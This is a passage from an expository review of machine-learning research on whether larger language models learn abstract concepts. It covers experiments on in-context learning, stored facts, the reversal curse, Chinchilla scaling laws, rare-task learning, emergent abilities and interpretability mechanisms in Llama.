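Properties of the data other than variety also matter. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence contained eight labelled images, followed by one for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either store the labels in its parameters or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label.

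To see whether the model had learned to copy labels from the sequence or to store them, the researchers tested it on characters that were not in the training data, with the arbitrary labels 0 and 1. Only copying could beat the 50 percent expected from guessing. The model learned to copy only if the training data was bursty, meaning that the same item occurs several times in quick succession, and contained many characters that were each rare. With 90 percent bursty sequences, going from 100 characters to 1,600 improved learning from context and weakened the storage of labels. Adding rotated and mirrored images raised the number of characters to 12,800 and improved learning from context further.

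Text has both properties. A surname that is very rare in English may occur twenty times in one article, so a model can predict it better by copying it from earlier in the article than by waiting to learn it.

When all characters were equally common, no model was good at both copying and storing labels. Models did both well when a character's frequency was proportional to 1/r, where r is its frequency rank. Under that distribution, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters make up about 29 percent of the data, so a model sees them often enough to store their labels, while copying is still useful for thousands of rare ones. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same law.

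Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, an older design that carries a running summary from one item to the next. These had the same training data as the transformer and as many parameters and layers, but never did better than chance at learning from context. The data properties therefore produce this kind of learning only in a network with a suitable design.

### Facts a model stores but cannot use

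A model may also store a fact in a form that it can't use. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one sentence each for six details such as the birth date and the employer. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of these people, and asked about the other half. The main model had 124 million parameters. Its accuracy depended on how the biographies presented the same facts:

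| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Even with a single biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each biographical detail with more than 99 percent accuracy. To find out where the model stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple detectors on its internal activity. With one biography per person, a detector could hardly identify the employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the preceding details, such as the birth date and university, instead of to the person. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the detector was nearly always right as soon as the person's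 name appeared. A question usually supplies only the name, so a stored fact helps to answer it only if the model has linked that fact to the name.

A model with 682 million parameters also failed when trained on one biography per person, even after 1,350 passes through the data. It had about 6,800 parameters per person, while roughly 23 are enough to store one person's details, by the later estimate of 2 bits per parameter. Accuracy on people with a single biography did rise when the training data described other people in varied ways. It reached 86.6 percent when training included the questions about half of the people from the start.

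### Combining two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether a model can combine facts without writing out the steps. For example, it should combine "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" to infer that Barack's wife was born in 1964. They trained a transformer with eight layers and roughly 57 million parameters on facts about an artificial world of 2,000 entities, with 20 facts about each. The training data contained all 40,000 single facts and some of the two-step facts that follow from them.

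How soon the model could work out unseen two-step facts depended mainly on the ratio of two-step facts to single facts in its training data. At a ratio of 7.2, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2 percent of unseen two-step facts right. It got nearly all of them right only after training for about 50 times as long, which is another case of grokking. At a ratio of 18, it got 96.7 percent right before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the world while keeping the ratio fixed made no real difference.

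A count of stored items explains why. If there are N single facts and the ratio is φ, storing everything takes (1 + φ)N entries. The general method needs at most 2N, because it looks up one fact in the lower layers and the next in the upper layers, and so keeps up to two copies of each. At a ratio of 7.2 the comparison is 8.2N against 2N, and at 18 it is 19N against 2N, so weight decay favours the general method more strongly. (A ratio of 18 also covers about 95 percent of the two-step facts that exist in this world, which leaves little to generalise to.)

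The need for two copies also limits what the model learns. Wang and colleagues kept 5 percent of the single facts out of all two-step examples, so the model trained on them only individually. On two-step questions that combined these facts, its accuracy was zero even after 2 million training steps. Nothing in the training data required the model to store a second copy of them in the upper layers. Larger models fitted the data in fewer steps but failed in the same way. Accuracy rose slowly when the researchers made the upper four layers use the same parameters as the lower four, so that the model needed to store each fact only once. This change halved the number of separate parameters in the layers, so the model with fewer parameters learned the more general rule.

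The ordinary design did succeed at comparing two entities, for example by age, even on facts that it had never compared in training. It looked up both ages in the same layers, so one copy of each was enough.

### Sentences that favour one rule over another

Variety in the training data can help a model learn a general rule without determining which rule it learns. A model could turn "The dog that has barked can swim" into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb ("has") or the main clause's auxiliary verb ("can"). Murty and colleagues varied the number of layers, while Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept it at six and changed the data.

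All their training questions fitted both rules. The models were also trained to repeat statements unchanged, and the researchers varied only these statements between datasets. In some, a clause interrupts the main clause, as in the example about the dog. Linguists call this centre embedding. In others, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "The dog can chase the cat that has barked". The researchers trained 50 models on each dataset, each from a different random starting point.

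None of the 50 models learned the structural rule when the statements to repeat had extra clauses only at the end, or when there were no statements to repeat. When all the statements had centre embedding, the models strongly favoured the rule, although their training data still contained no question that required it. A plausible explanation is that in simple sentences the nearest noun is enough to predict the verb, whereas a clause between a noun and its verb forces the model to track which noun belongs to which verb. The model may then apply what it learned from repeating statements to the questions.

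The number of different sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than five, models handled the structures in their training data but not others. With 5 to 20, the results fluctuated during training and differed between starting points. With 50 or more, models reliably learned the structural rule. But when 99 percent of the statements had no centre embedding, greater variety made the models settle on the wrong rule, which was to move the first auxiliary.

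When trained on certain mixtures of the two sentence types, some of the models whose behaviour became stable applied the structural rule to every test sentence, and others applied it to none. These models differed only in their random seeds, so the number of parameters and the training data together did not determine which concept a model learned.

### The reversal curse

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, but in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a failure that didn't disappear with size. They invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and gave GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, further training on them. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name first or all with the description first.

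| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than it gave a random name from the data. Varied wording helped in the biography experiments, but it didn't help here because every wording had the same order. Adding other facts in both orders didn't help either, although a model could have learned from them that statements of this kind are reversible. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model failed in the same way.

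GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. However, Llama models without such training had the gap too.

GPT-4 easily reverses the statement "A is B" when it is in the prompt. So the model has learned that identity works in both directions, but it applies this to new instances in the prompt and not to the facts in its parameters, and whether it "has" the concept depends on which of these is tested.

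*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the curse to the training objective, which scores each token only given the tokens before it. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but does not directly train the probability of A after B, which the reversed question depends on. Bayes' rule relates the two probabilities, but the loss has no term that requires the model to follow it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gives this explanation some support. GLM, a model whose training involves filling gaps in a text, got about 80 percent on one reversal task, while Llama got 0 percent.

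Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the reversal curse occurs because transformers fail to bind what they learn about an entity into one concept. They attribute this failure to representations of concepts that are inconsistent and entangled with one another. This may be compatible with the first explanation, since a training objective that works in one direction does little to make a model form a single concept.

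*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) uses four sets of reversal tests to compare two kinds of training that hide parts of a text. Models trained on "A is B" answered reversed questions only if training had explicitly required them to predict A. Even then, measurements of their internal activity suggested that they had stored "A is B" and "B is A" as two separate entries. If so, this training supplies the second fact rather than teaching the abstract relation, and a model can pass a reversal test without having the concept the test is meant to detect.

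*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) disputes that next-token training makes the reversal curse unavoidable. It reports that adding a certain kind of regularising example to the training data is enough for even a one-layer transformer to learn to reverse facts.

The reversal curse persists under ordinary next-token training unless the data or the objective changes. It is much less clear how often it affects the largest models of 2026, because their developers may have added reversed examples, and a model that reasons in writing might list likely answers and check each one in the forward direction.

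### Whether the right data comes with scale

Defenders of the size argument can rightly reply that models with hundreds of billions of parameters train on a large part of the internet, not on 64 tasks or one biography per person. On the internet, important facts occur in many wordings and orders, and centre embedding is common. The thresholds may also be modest. When Raventós and colleagues went from 8 to 32 numbers per task, the threshold rose only from about 16,000 tasks to about 65,000, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. If a model has a trillion parameters, its training data was probably vast and varied, so it is reasonable to expect that the model has learned many abstract concepts.

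This is a sound rule for forecasting, but it depends on the data. Model size and data variety usually grow together because developers increase both, but one can increase without the other. Llama 3.1 8B trained on about as much text as the 405-billion-parameter model, so by this reasoning we should expect the same benefit from varied data in a model a fiftieth of the size. More parameters did not make up for narrow data in the biography, two-step or reversal experiments, and in the regression experiment, adding parameters to the smaller model increased the variety it needed. Apart from establishing that a model can represent a concept, its size makes learning the concept less surprising mainly because it suggests what the training data contained.

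More text does not guarantee enough variety for each concept either. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) observe that the curse still appears after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the same law of frequencies that helped models learn from context. Suppose the r-th most common fact occurs C/r times. The rarest facts, at about rank C, then occur once, and every fact beyond rank C/2 occurs fewer than two times. Ten times as much text makes each of the old facts ten times as common, but it also adds new rare ones, so about half of all facts still occur only once, in one wording and one order. Golovneva and colleagues improved performance on reversal tasks without adding parameters by using each training text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names left intact.

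A model's size can still affect what it learns from varied data. Raventós and colleagues needed a larger transformer, with 12 layers, to match ridge regression on tasks with 32 numbers. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, larger models needed fewer training steps to learn what the data allowed. Apart from those on the reversal curse, these experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters, so they don't rule out that much larger models need less variety for some concepts.

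## What additional parameters make learnable

When developers train models of different sizes on the same text, the larger ones predict new text better. The improvement is regular enough to fit a formula, known as a scaling law, and the best case for the importance of size starts from it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted their final loss with

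L(N, D) = L₀ + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the additional loss of a perfectly trained model that has only N parameters. B/Dᵇ is the further loss that comes from ending the training after D tokens.

The published constants were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a graph in the paper and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the fit worse. Their own estimate is

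L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

in units of 1.44 bits per token. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the main results also hold under three different ways of counting the models' parameters.

### A gap that more data doesn't close

The corrected formula gives the following values for three well-known models and two imaginary ones.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss due to size | Loss due to limited training | Total loss |
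|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| Imaginary | 11 billion | unlimited | 0.16 | 0 | 1.97 |
| Imaginary | 1 billion | unlimited | 0.36 | 0 | 2.17 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla with about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, so a higher parameter count doesn't guarantee a better model.

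According to the formula, a model with 11 billion parameters could match Chinchilla if it had enough text, but the loss of a model with one billion would stay 0.2 higher than Chinchilla's, or about 0.3 bits per token, even with unlimited text. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) conclude that a sufficiently small model never learns part of the data, however long it trains. They quote exponents of about 0.46 and 0.51 for this law, which match neither fit, but the conclusion follows for any positive a. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted a similar sum, with training steps in place of tokens, that also contains a term only a larger model can reduce.

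Huang and colleagues call their argument phenomenological because a power law measured on finite data may not hold as the data grows without limit. Like other scaling laws for loss, the formula doesn't show what the small model misses.

### Which features a network keeps

To find out what the small model fails to learn, Huang and colleagues analysed a simple network that learns many tasks at once. Its input is a list of random numbers, and each task requires computing certain features of that list. No two tasks share a feature. All tasks use the same layer of units, but each has its own output weights. A layer of w units can keep w features.

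Suppose the layer lacks feature j of task k. The squared error on examples of task k is then higher by λₖⱼ, the strength of that feature. If task k makes up a share πₖ of the data, the average loss is higher by

uₖⱼ = πₖ · λₖⱼ

which Huang and colleagues call the feature's utility. The lowest possible loss therefore comes from keeping the w features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

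In the simplest case there are two tasks, a common one with a frequency of 0.95 and a rare one with 0.05. In both, the strength of feature j is 1/j², so the strengths are 1, 0.25, 0.11 and so on. The features then enter in this order:

| Width | Feature added | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | common task, feature 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | common task, feature 2 | 0.238 |
| 3 | common task, feature 3 | 0.106 |
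| 4 | common task, feature 4 | 0.059 |
| 5 | rare task, feature 1 | 0.050 |
| 6 | common task, feature 5 | 0.038 |
| 7 | common task, feature 6 | 0.026 |
| 8 | common task, feature 7 | 0.019 |
| 9 | common task, feature 8 | 0.015 |
| 10 | rare task, feature 2 | 0.013 |

When a network with four units trains on the mixture, it learns nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data. If the same network trained on the rare task alone, it would learn four of that task's features, which account for 87 percent of the signal. In the mixture, replacing the fourth common feature with the first rare one would raise the average loss by 0.009, so the network learns the common feature.

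The rarer a task is, the wider the model must be to learn it. With these strengths, the model learns the rare task's first feature at a width of about √((1 − π)/π), where π is the task's frequency. That is 10 units for a task that makes up 1 percent of the data, 100 for one in 10,000 and 1,000 for one in a million. Raising the frequency has the same effect as adding units. If the task makes up 6 percent of the data instead of 5, the model needs a width of only four to learn the first feature, and at 21 percent it needs a width of two.

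In experiments with 32 tasks, the loss on each task closely followed these predictions. Six networks trained for a million steps, ten times the usual length, and still didn't learn the tasks that their width excluded. When tasks also differed in complexity, meaning how many features they needed, a feature of a rarer task could enter before one of a more common task. Frequency alone therefore no longer predicted the order, but utility still predicted the losses.

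The four-unit network can represent either task, but not all the features of both. Similarly, a small language model may be able to represent any one of a thousand concepts but lack the capacity for all of them, in which case the training data determines which ones it doesn't learn.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking by utility describes where training ends, but gradient descent has to reach that point from very few examples. In one experiment, a task that made up only 0.25 percent of the data competed with 31 others for the same units. Huang and colleagues argue that small networks learn something from each rare example but lose it to interference before the next one arrives.

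They illustrate this with a single unit and two tasks. The unit's weights point in some direction between the common task's feature, at an angle of 0, and the rare task's feature, at 90 degrees. An example of the rare task turns the weights slightly towards 90 degrees, and every example of the common task turns them back. If the angle is θ₀ after a rare example, then after G common examples it is about

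θ_G ≈ θ₀ · e^(−2ηG)

where η is the step length of gradient descent. With η = 0.01, 82 percent of the change is left after 10 common examples, 14 percent after 100 and practically nothing after 500. A second unit solves the problem, because one unit can then settle on each task.

In wider networks, common tasks cause less interference because the network has less left to learn about them. Huang and colleagues prove that the update from the common tasks is never larger than

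2 · √(λ₁ · δ)

where λ₁ is the highest utility among the common features and δ is the part of the common tasks' signal that the network doesn't yet capture. A wide network soon captures nearly all of it. Cutting δ to a hundredth lowers this limit to a tenth, so what the network learned from a rare example is more likely to survive until the next one.

They tested this by changing only the timing of the examples. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied enough examples in one batch to keep its overall frequency the same. In narrow networks, the task's signal rose after each of these batches and then fell back almost to zero. Wider networks kept part of the signal each time and built on it. Longer gaps weakened learning at every width, but far more in narrow networks. Because the overall frequency stayed the same, a shortage of examples can't explain the difference.

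### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in OLMo, an open design for language models. They trained models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The models differed mainly in width, although the smallest also had fewer layers. The researchers trained them on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two artificial tasks. For these tasks, they picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a token that means "true" if the first token's number is smaller than the second's, or by a different token that means "false" if it isn't. For example, "pony" means "true" in "address analyze pony", so the number for "address" is smaller than the number for "analyze". In the addition task, the third token is the one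 whose number is the sum of the first two tokens' numbers modulo 100.

Each task has 10,000 possible examples, and half of them never appeared in training. A model could answer the unseen examples correctly only if it had worked out the hidden order or the rule of addition. The frequency of inserted examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one in every ten batches. Over about 50,000 batches, the lowest rate gives about 5,000 inserted examples, so a model would see each training example once on average.

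Larger models learned tasks that appeared much less often in training than smaller models needed, and they generalized to unseen examples. On modular addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only when the task was frequent enough. At the same overall frequency, loss on the comparison task was higher when 100 examples appeared together every 100 batches than when one appeared in every batch.

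Comparing models with equal general performance is more informative. Huang and colleagues plotted models' loss on the comparison task against their loss on ordinary text. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve. Larger models moved along it faster, but a smaller model with the same loss on ordinary text was about as good at the task. At one example per batch, the curves separated as the smaller models' task loss levelled off, one size after another, while their loss on ordinary text continued to fall. At this frequency, larger models also reached a lower task loss for the same amount of computation.

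The models' internal activity changed in parallel. In the comparison task, the tokens lay in their hidden order along a single direction in the first layer. Replacing a token's position along this direction with another token's changed the model's answer accordingly in 96 percent of cases, so the model was using the order and not merely storing it. For modular addition, the measure was the number of frequencies in the circular representation that small networks use for such sums. Larger models, and models that saw the tasks more often, acquired these features faster, and models with more of them did better on unseen examples.

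To measure interference, the researchers took the first-layer units that mattered most for the comparison task and compared the direction of each update to those units with the direction that would most improve the task. In the model with 20 million parameters, the part of the update that came from ordinary text had an average similarity of 0.10 to this direction, but the similarity varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with a billion parameters, the average was below 0.0001 and the similarity varied much less. Part of this difference is probably due to geometry, since random directions overlap more in fewer dimensions. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' explanation that the small model's similarities come mostly from random collisions, but it means that the measurement doesn't identify a special mechanism in larger models.

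### What this means for the size argument

All the OLMo models were large enough for these tasks. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed learned addition modulo 113 with roughly 230,000 parameters, and the smallest OLMo model has about 7 million, including its token representations. Size changed the probability that training would find parameter values that solve the tasks, P(learned given representable). The simple size argument assumes that this probability is high.

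This is a reason to expect more from larger models, and it qualifies the earlier conclusion that spare capacity weakens the pressure to find rules. A model can learn a rare rule only if it retains traces of the rule's examples long enough for them to accumulate. Huang and colleagues suggest that memorisation can support abstraction, because a model that retains individual examples for longer has more of them to generalise from. Extra capacity may make memorising easier and still lead to a general rule.

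The effect depends on frequency, though, and they suggest that raising a task's frequency might be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. A concept missing from a small model may just be too rare in that model's training data, so its absence doesn't show that learning it requires a large model.

Huang and colleagues present their theory as a partial explanation of scaling, complementary to explanations based on limits on what a model can represent and differences in how many examples it needs. They did not test larger language models, heavily over-trained ones or extreme task frequencies. They also did not vary task complexity in the OLMo experiments, because they know of no easy way to define it for natural tasks. Their mathematical results are for a linear network, so applying them to transformers depends on the measurements being similar in both.

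### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had already proposed that scale adds skills in order of use. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of indivisible units, such as a fact or an algorithm, which it has either learned or not learned. The k-th most useful skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to

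pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

A model that has learned the first n skills still has excess loss from all the others, and the sum of their frequencies is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the total number of parameters N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). A long series of jumps therefore produces a smooth power law. With α = 0.083, the value measured in the Pythia series of language models, doubling the number of skills removes less than 6 percent of the excess loss, so learning a single skill has no noticeable effect on the average loss.

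In one experiment, a network with up to 500 hidden units had to learn 500 small puzzles. Each puzzle was to determine whether three particular digits of a binary string contained an odd number of ones. As the network grew, the average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each puzzle stayed high until the network reached a certain size and then dropped.

The evidence from language is weaker. The Pythia models' loss dropped at one size on a few tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the tokens with several improvements depend on many skills. They concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that some sharp drops could be noise, since they didn't have several training runs for each size. They also grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions by the parameters they depended on. In many groups, the predictions shared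 a recognisable skill, including the abstract one of continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08, and the uncertainty is at least 0.2.

In this model, extra parameters only provide room for more skills, and learning each skill also requires a minimum number of training examples. Michaud and colleagues note that larger networks learn from fewer examples, an effect their model leaves out. Reduced interference could partly explain this effect. They also treat skills as independent, though some clearly build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares their theory with a "Domino" model, where skills are learned in sequence, but doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

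### Less overlap between features

A small model may also have the same features as a large one, but less clearly separated. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this possibility in a network trained to compress a long list of features into m dimensions and then restore it. With weak superposition, the network keeps the most frequent features and drops the rest, so the loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the dropped features. This resembles the account by Michaud and colleagues, and the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

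With strong superposition, the network represents all the features at once, and the loss comes from the overlaps between them. When many directions share m dimensions, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. Because this relation comes from geometry, it held for many frequency distributions, though not for extremely uneven ones.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating the models' vectors for output tokens as features. All the models showed strong superposition, and the squared overlaps between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^(−0.91), close to the predicted exponent of −1. For the Chinchilla models, the exponent was about −0.88. Parameters in those models grow roughly as m^2.5,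 so tripling the width requires about sixteen times as many parameters and reduces that part of the loss to a little over a third of its previous value.

If this account is right, larger models can tell concepts apart more reliably than smaller ones, which could matter a great deal for a task that uses many features at once. They wouldn't necessarily have concepts that smaller models lack. But the evidence is indirect. The toy network has no transformer layers, tokens aren't abstract concepts, and a matching exponent doesn't prove that overlap causes the loss. Liu and colleagues also point out that models above 70 billion parameters have tended to grow in depth more than in width. They therefore expect a different limit, the processing that the layers can do, to become important at the sizes the argument is about, hundreds of billions of parameters.

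### Whether abilities appear suddenly

These theories differ on whether a larger model gains new skills or improves the ones it has, which is also at issue in the dispute over emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collects the main evidence for sudden gains. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems, mainly with three-digit numbers, until they reached 13 billion parameters. Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

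According to "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability, and it varies with other features of the model. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Gopher rose clearly above chance at 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla at 70 billion. Writing out intermediate steps helped with eight-digit addition from 40 million parameters upwards, in models with additional training for it, while GPT-3 needed 175 billion to add four- and five-digit numbers directly.

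In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, accuracy and exact match can jump while the probabilities behind them improve smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰:

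| Chance of getting each token right | Surprisal per token | Score on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.51 bits | 3% |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 bits | 90% |

On a graph of the scores, the ability would seem to appear somewhere between 70 and 90 percent, although the model had been improving all along. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had acknowledged this possibility, reporting that in six tasks with apparent jumps, the loss on the correct answers improved even among models whose scores were still close to chance. But it described this as at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared in multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer for a small error to spoil.

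Smooth measures can mislead as well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options per question, and the correct answer appears equally often in each position. A model that is always certain of the first option has an average score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. A steady improvement on this measure can therefore include gains unrelated to the ability being tested.

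The same paper found that abilities appeared once the training loss fell below a certain threshold, and that this threshold remained when performance was measured continuously. In a passage that Havlík quotes, it proposes defining an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Under this definition, parameter count has no special role, since more data can also lower the loss. The OLMo results suggest a limit to this proposal, because when the comparison task was rare, larger models were better at it than smaller ones with the same loss on ordinary text.

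The dispute remained open in 2025 and 2026. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (2025) rejects the claim that changing the metric makes the jumps disappear, and points to discontinuities in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. Lu and colleagues, cited by Havlík, attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of learning from context, memory and linguistic knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), researchers who measured the loss separately for different groups of examples found breakthroughs that the average hides. Those breakthroughs occurred during training, not between models of different sizes, but they show that a smooth average is poor evidence that each skill improves smoothly.

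The evidence differs between abilities. Scoring only whole answers clearly exaggerates some jumps in performance, especially in arithmetic, but other jumps remain under more suitable measures. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a new ability if they could estimate how often the underlying skill helps to predict the training text. Huang and colleagues note that this is difficult to estimate because examples of one task can be written in many ways. Without such estimates, researchers can tell little from a parameter count about which concept a model will learn next.

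## Abstract concepts measured inside models of different sizes

Researchers also examine the internal activity of trained models, because loss and test scores don't show whether a model represents the concept behind its answers. Several have compared models of different sizes this way. Larger models tend to represent abstract concepts more clearly, but models of similar size can differ just as much, and the effect of size is often hard to separate from the effects of training and data.

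### Finding a concept in a network's activity

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's internal state. If x is the state at some layer, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers train w and b so that p is close to 1 when the input has the property (a plural noun, say) and close to 0 when it doesn't.

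A probe can memorise its training labels, just as a network can. The states of the largest GPT-2 model have 1,600 dimensions, so a linear probe trained on 54 sentences can usually fit any labels. Only the probe's accuracy on new inputs, preferably ones with a different surface form, is evidence that the model represents the concept.

Even a probe that passes this test doesn't show that the model uses the property. If a state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the later layers use only x₁, a probe could read x₂ perfectly, yet changing x₂ would not affect the output. The input text already contains most of the information that researchers probe for, so being able to read some of it a few layers later is not very surprising.

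Interventions test more directly whether a model uses a concept. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy the activity of one component from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes as expected if that component represents the concept. In ablation, they disable a component and check whether the model loses the related ability. Both methods are imperfect because they may put the network into a state that no real text would produce.

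Researchers must also decide which part of the activity to change. Because of superposition, a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, mention a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. This second network learns a long list of directions vᵢ and rewrites each state as

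x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + ε

where b is a constant, only a few of the strengths fᵢ differ from zero, and ε is the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Many of the directions turn out to have a recognisable meaning, and researchers can strengthen or remove them one at a time.

### A three-stage mechanism for abstract rules

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used such tools to explain how a language model continues an unfamiliar pattern. Their main subject was Llama-3.1 70B, and a typical prompt was

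iac, ilege, iac
ptest, yi, ptest
ks, ixe, …

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Other prompts used the rule ABB. The researchers drew the tokens at random, so associations between particular tokens couldn't help, and the model still answered 95 percent of the prompts correctly.

The mechanism consists of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. At position i, a head computes

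outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is a "value" vector from position j, which can't be later than i. The weight aᵢⱼ is large if a "query" vector at position i matches a "key" vector at position j. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, 5,120 heads in all. Yang and colleagues found that a fairly small number of them carry out three steps:

1. *Tokens become variables.* In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third token of each complete example with the two before it. In an ABA example it matches the first token, and in an ABB example the second. The value vector that the head copies from the matching position mainly represents that position's place in the example, not the token there. So "iac" and "ptest" both get the label "same as the first item", which is the variable A.
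2. *The pattern continues over variables.* In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt attend to the third item of each complete example and copy its variable. The prediction at this stage is A.
3. *The variable becomes a token.* In later layers, "retrieval heads" attend to the item in the unfinished example that corresponds to A, and copy the token itself, "ks", towards the output.

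The main evidence comes from pairs of prompts with different rules but the same answer:

| Prompt | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| iac, ilege, iac / ptest, yi, ptest / ks, ixe | ABA | ks |
| ilege, iac, iac / yi, ptest, ptest / ixe, ks | ABB | ks |

The third token of each complete example is also the same in both prompts. If a head represents only tokens, copying its activity at these positions from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it represents variables, the model should now apply ABB to the first prompt and answer "ixe", which is the right answer to neither prompt. Yang and colleagues measured the effect as

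s = (z*_ixe − z*_ks) − (z_ixe − z_ks)

where z is the score that the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the asterisk marks the run with copied activity. Patching at the third tokens had this effect in early layers, and patching at the end of the prompt had it in middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers used pairs with the same rule but swapped tokens, and the effect appeared in later layers.

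Several other tests supported this finding. A probe trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98 percent accurate on completely different tokens. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero, but disabling the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers did so only when hardly any heads were left.

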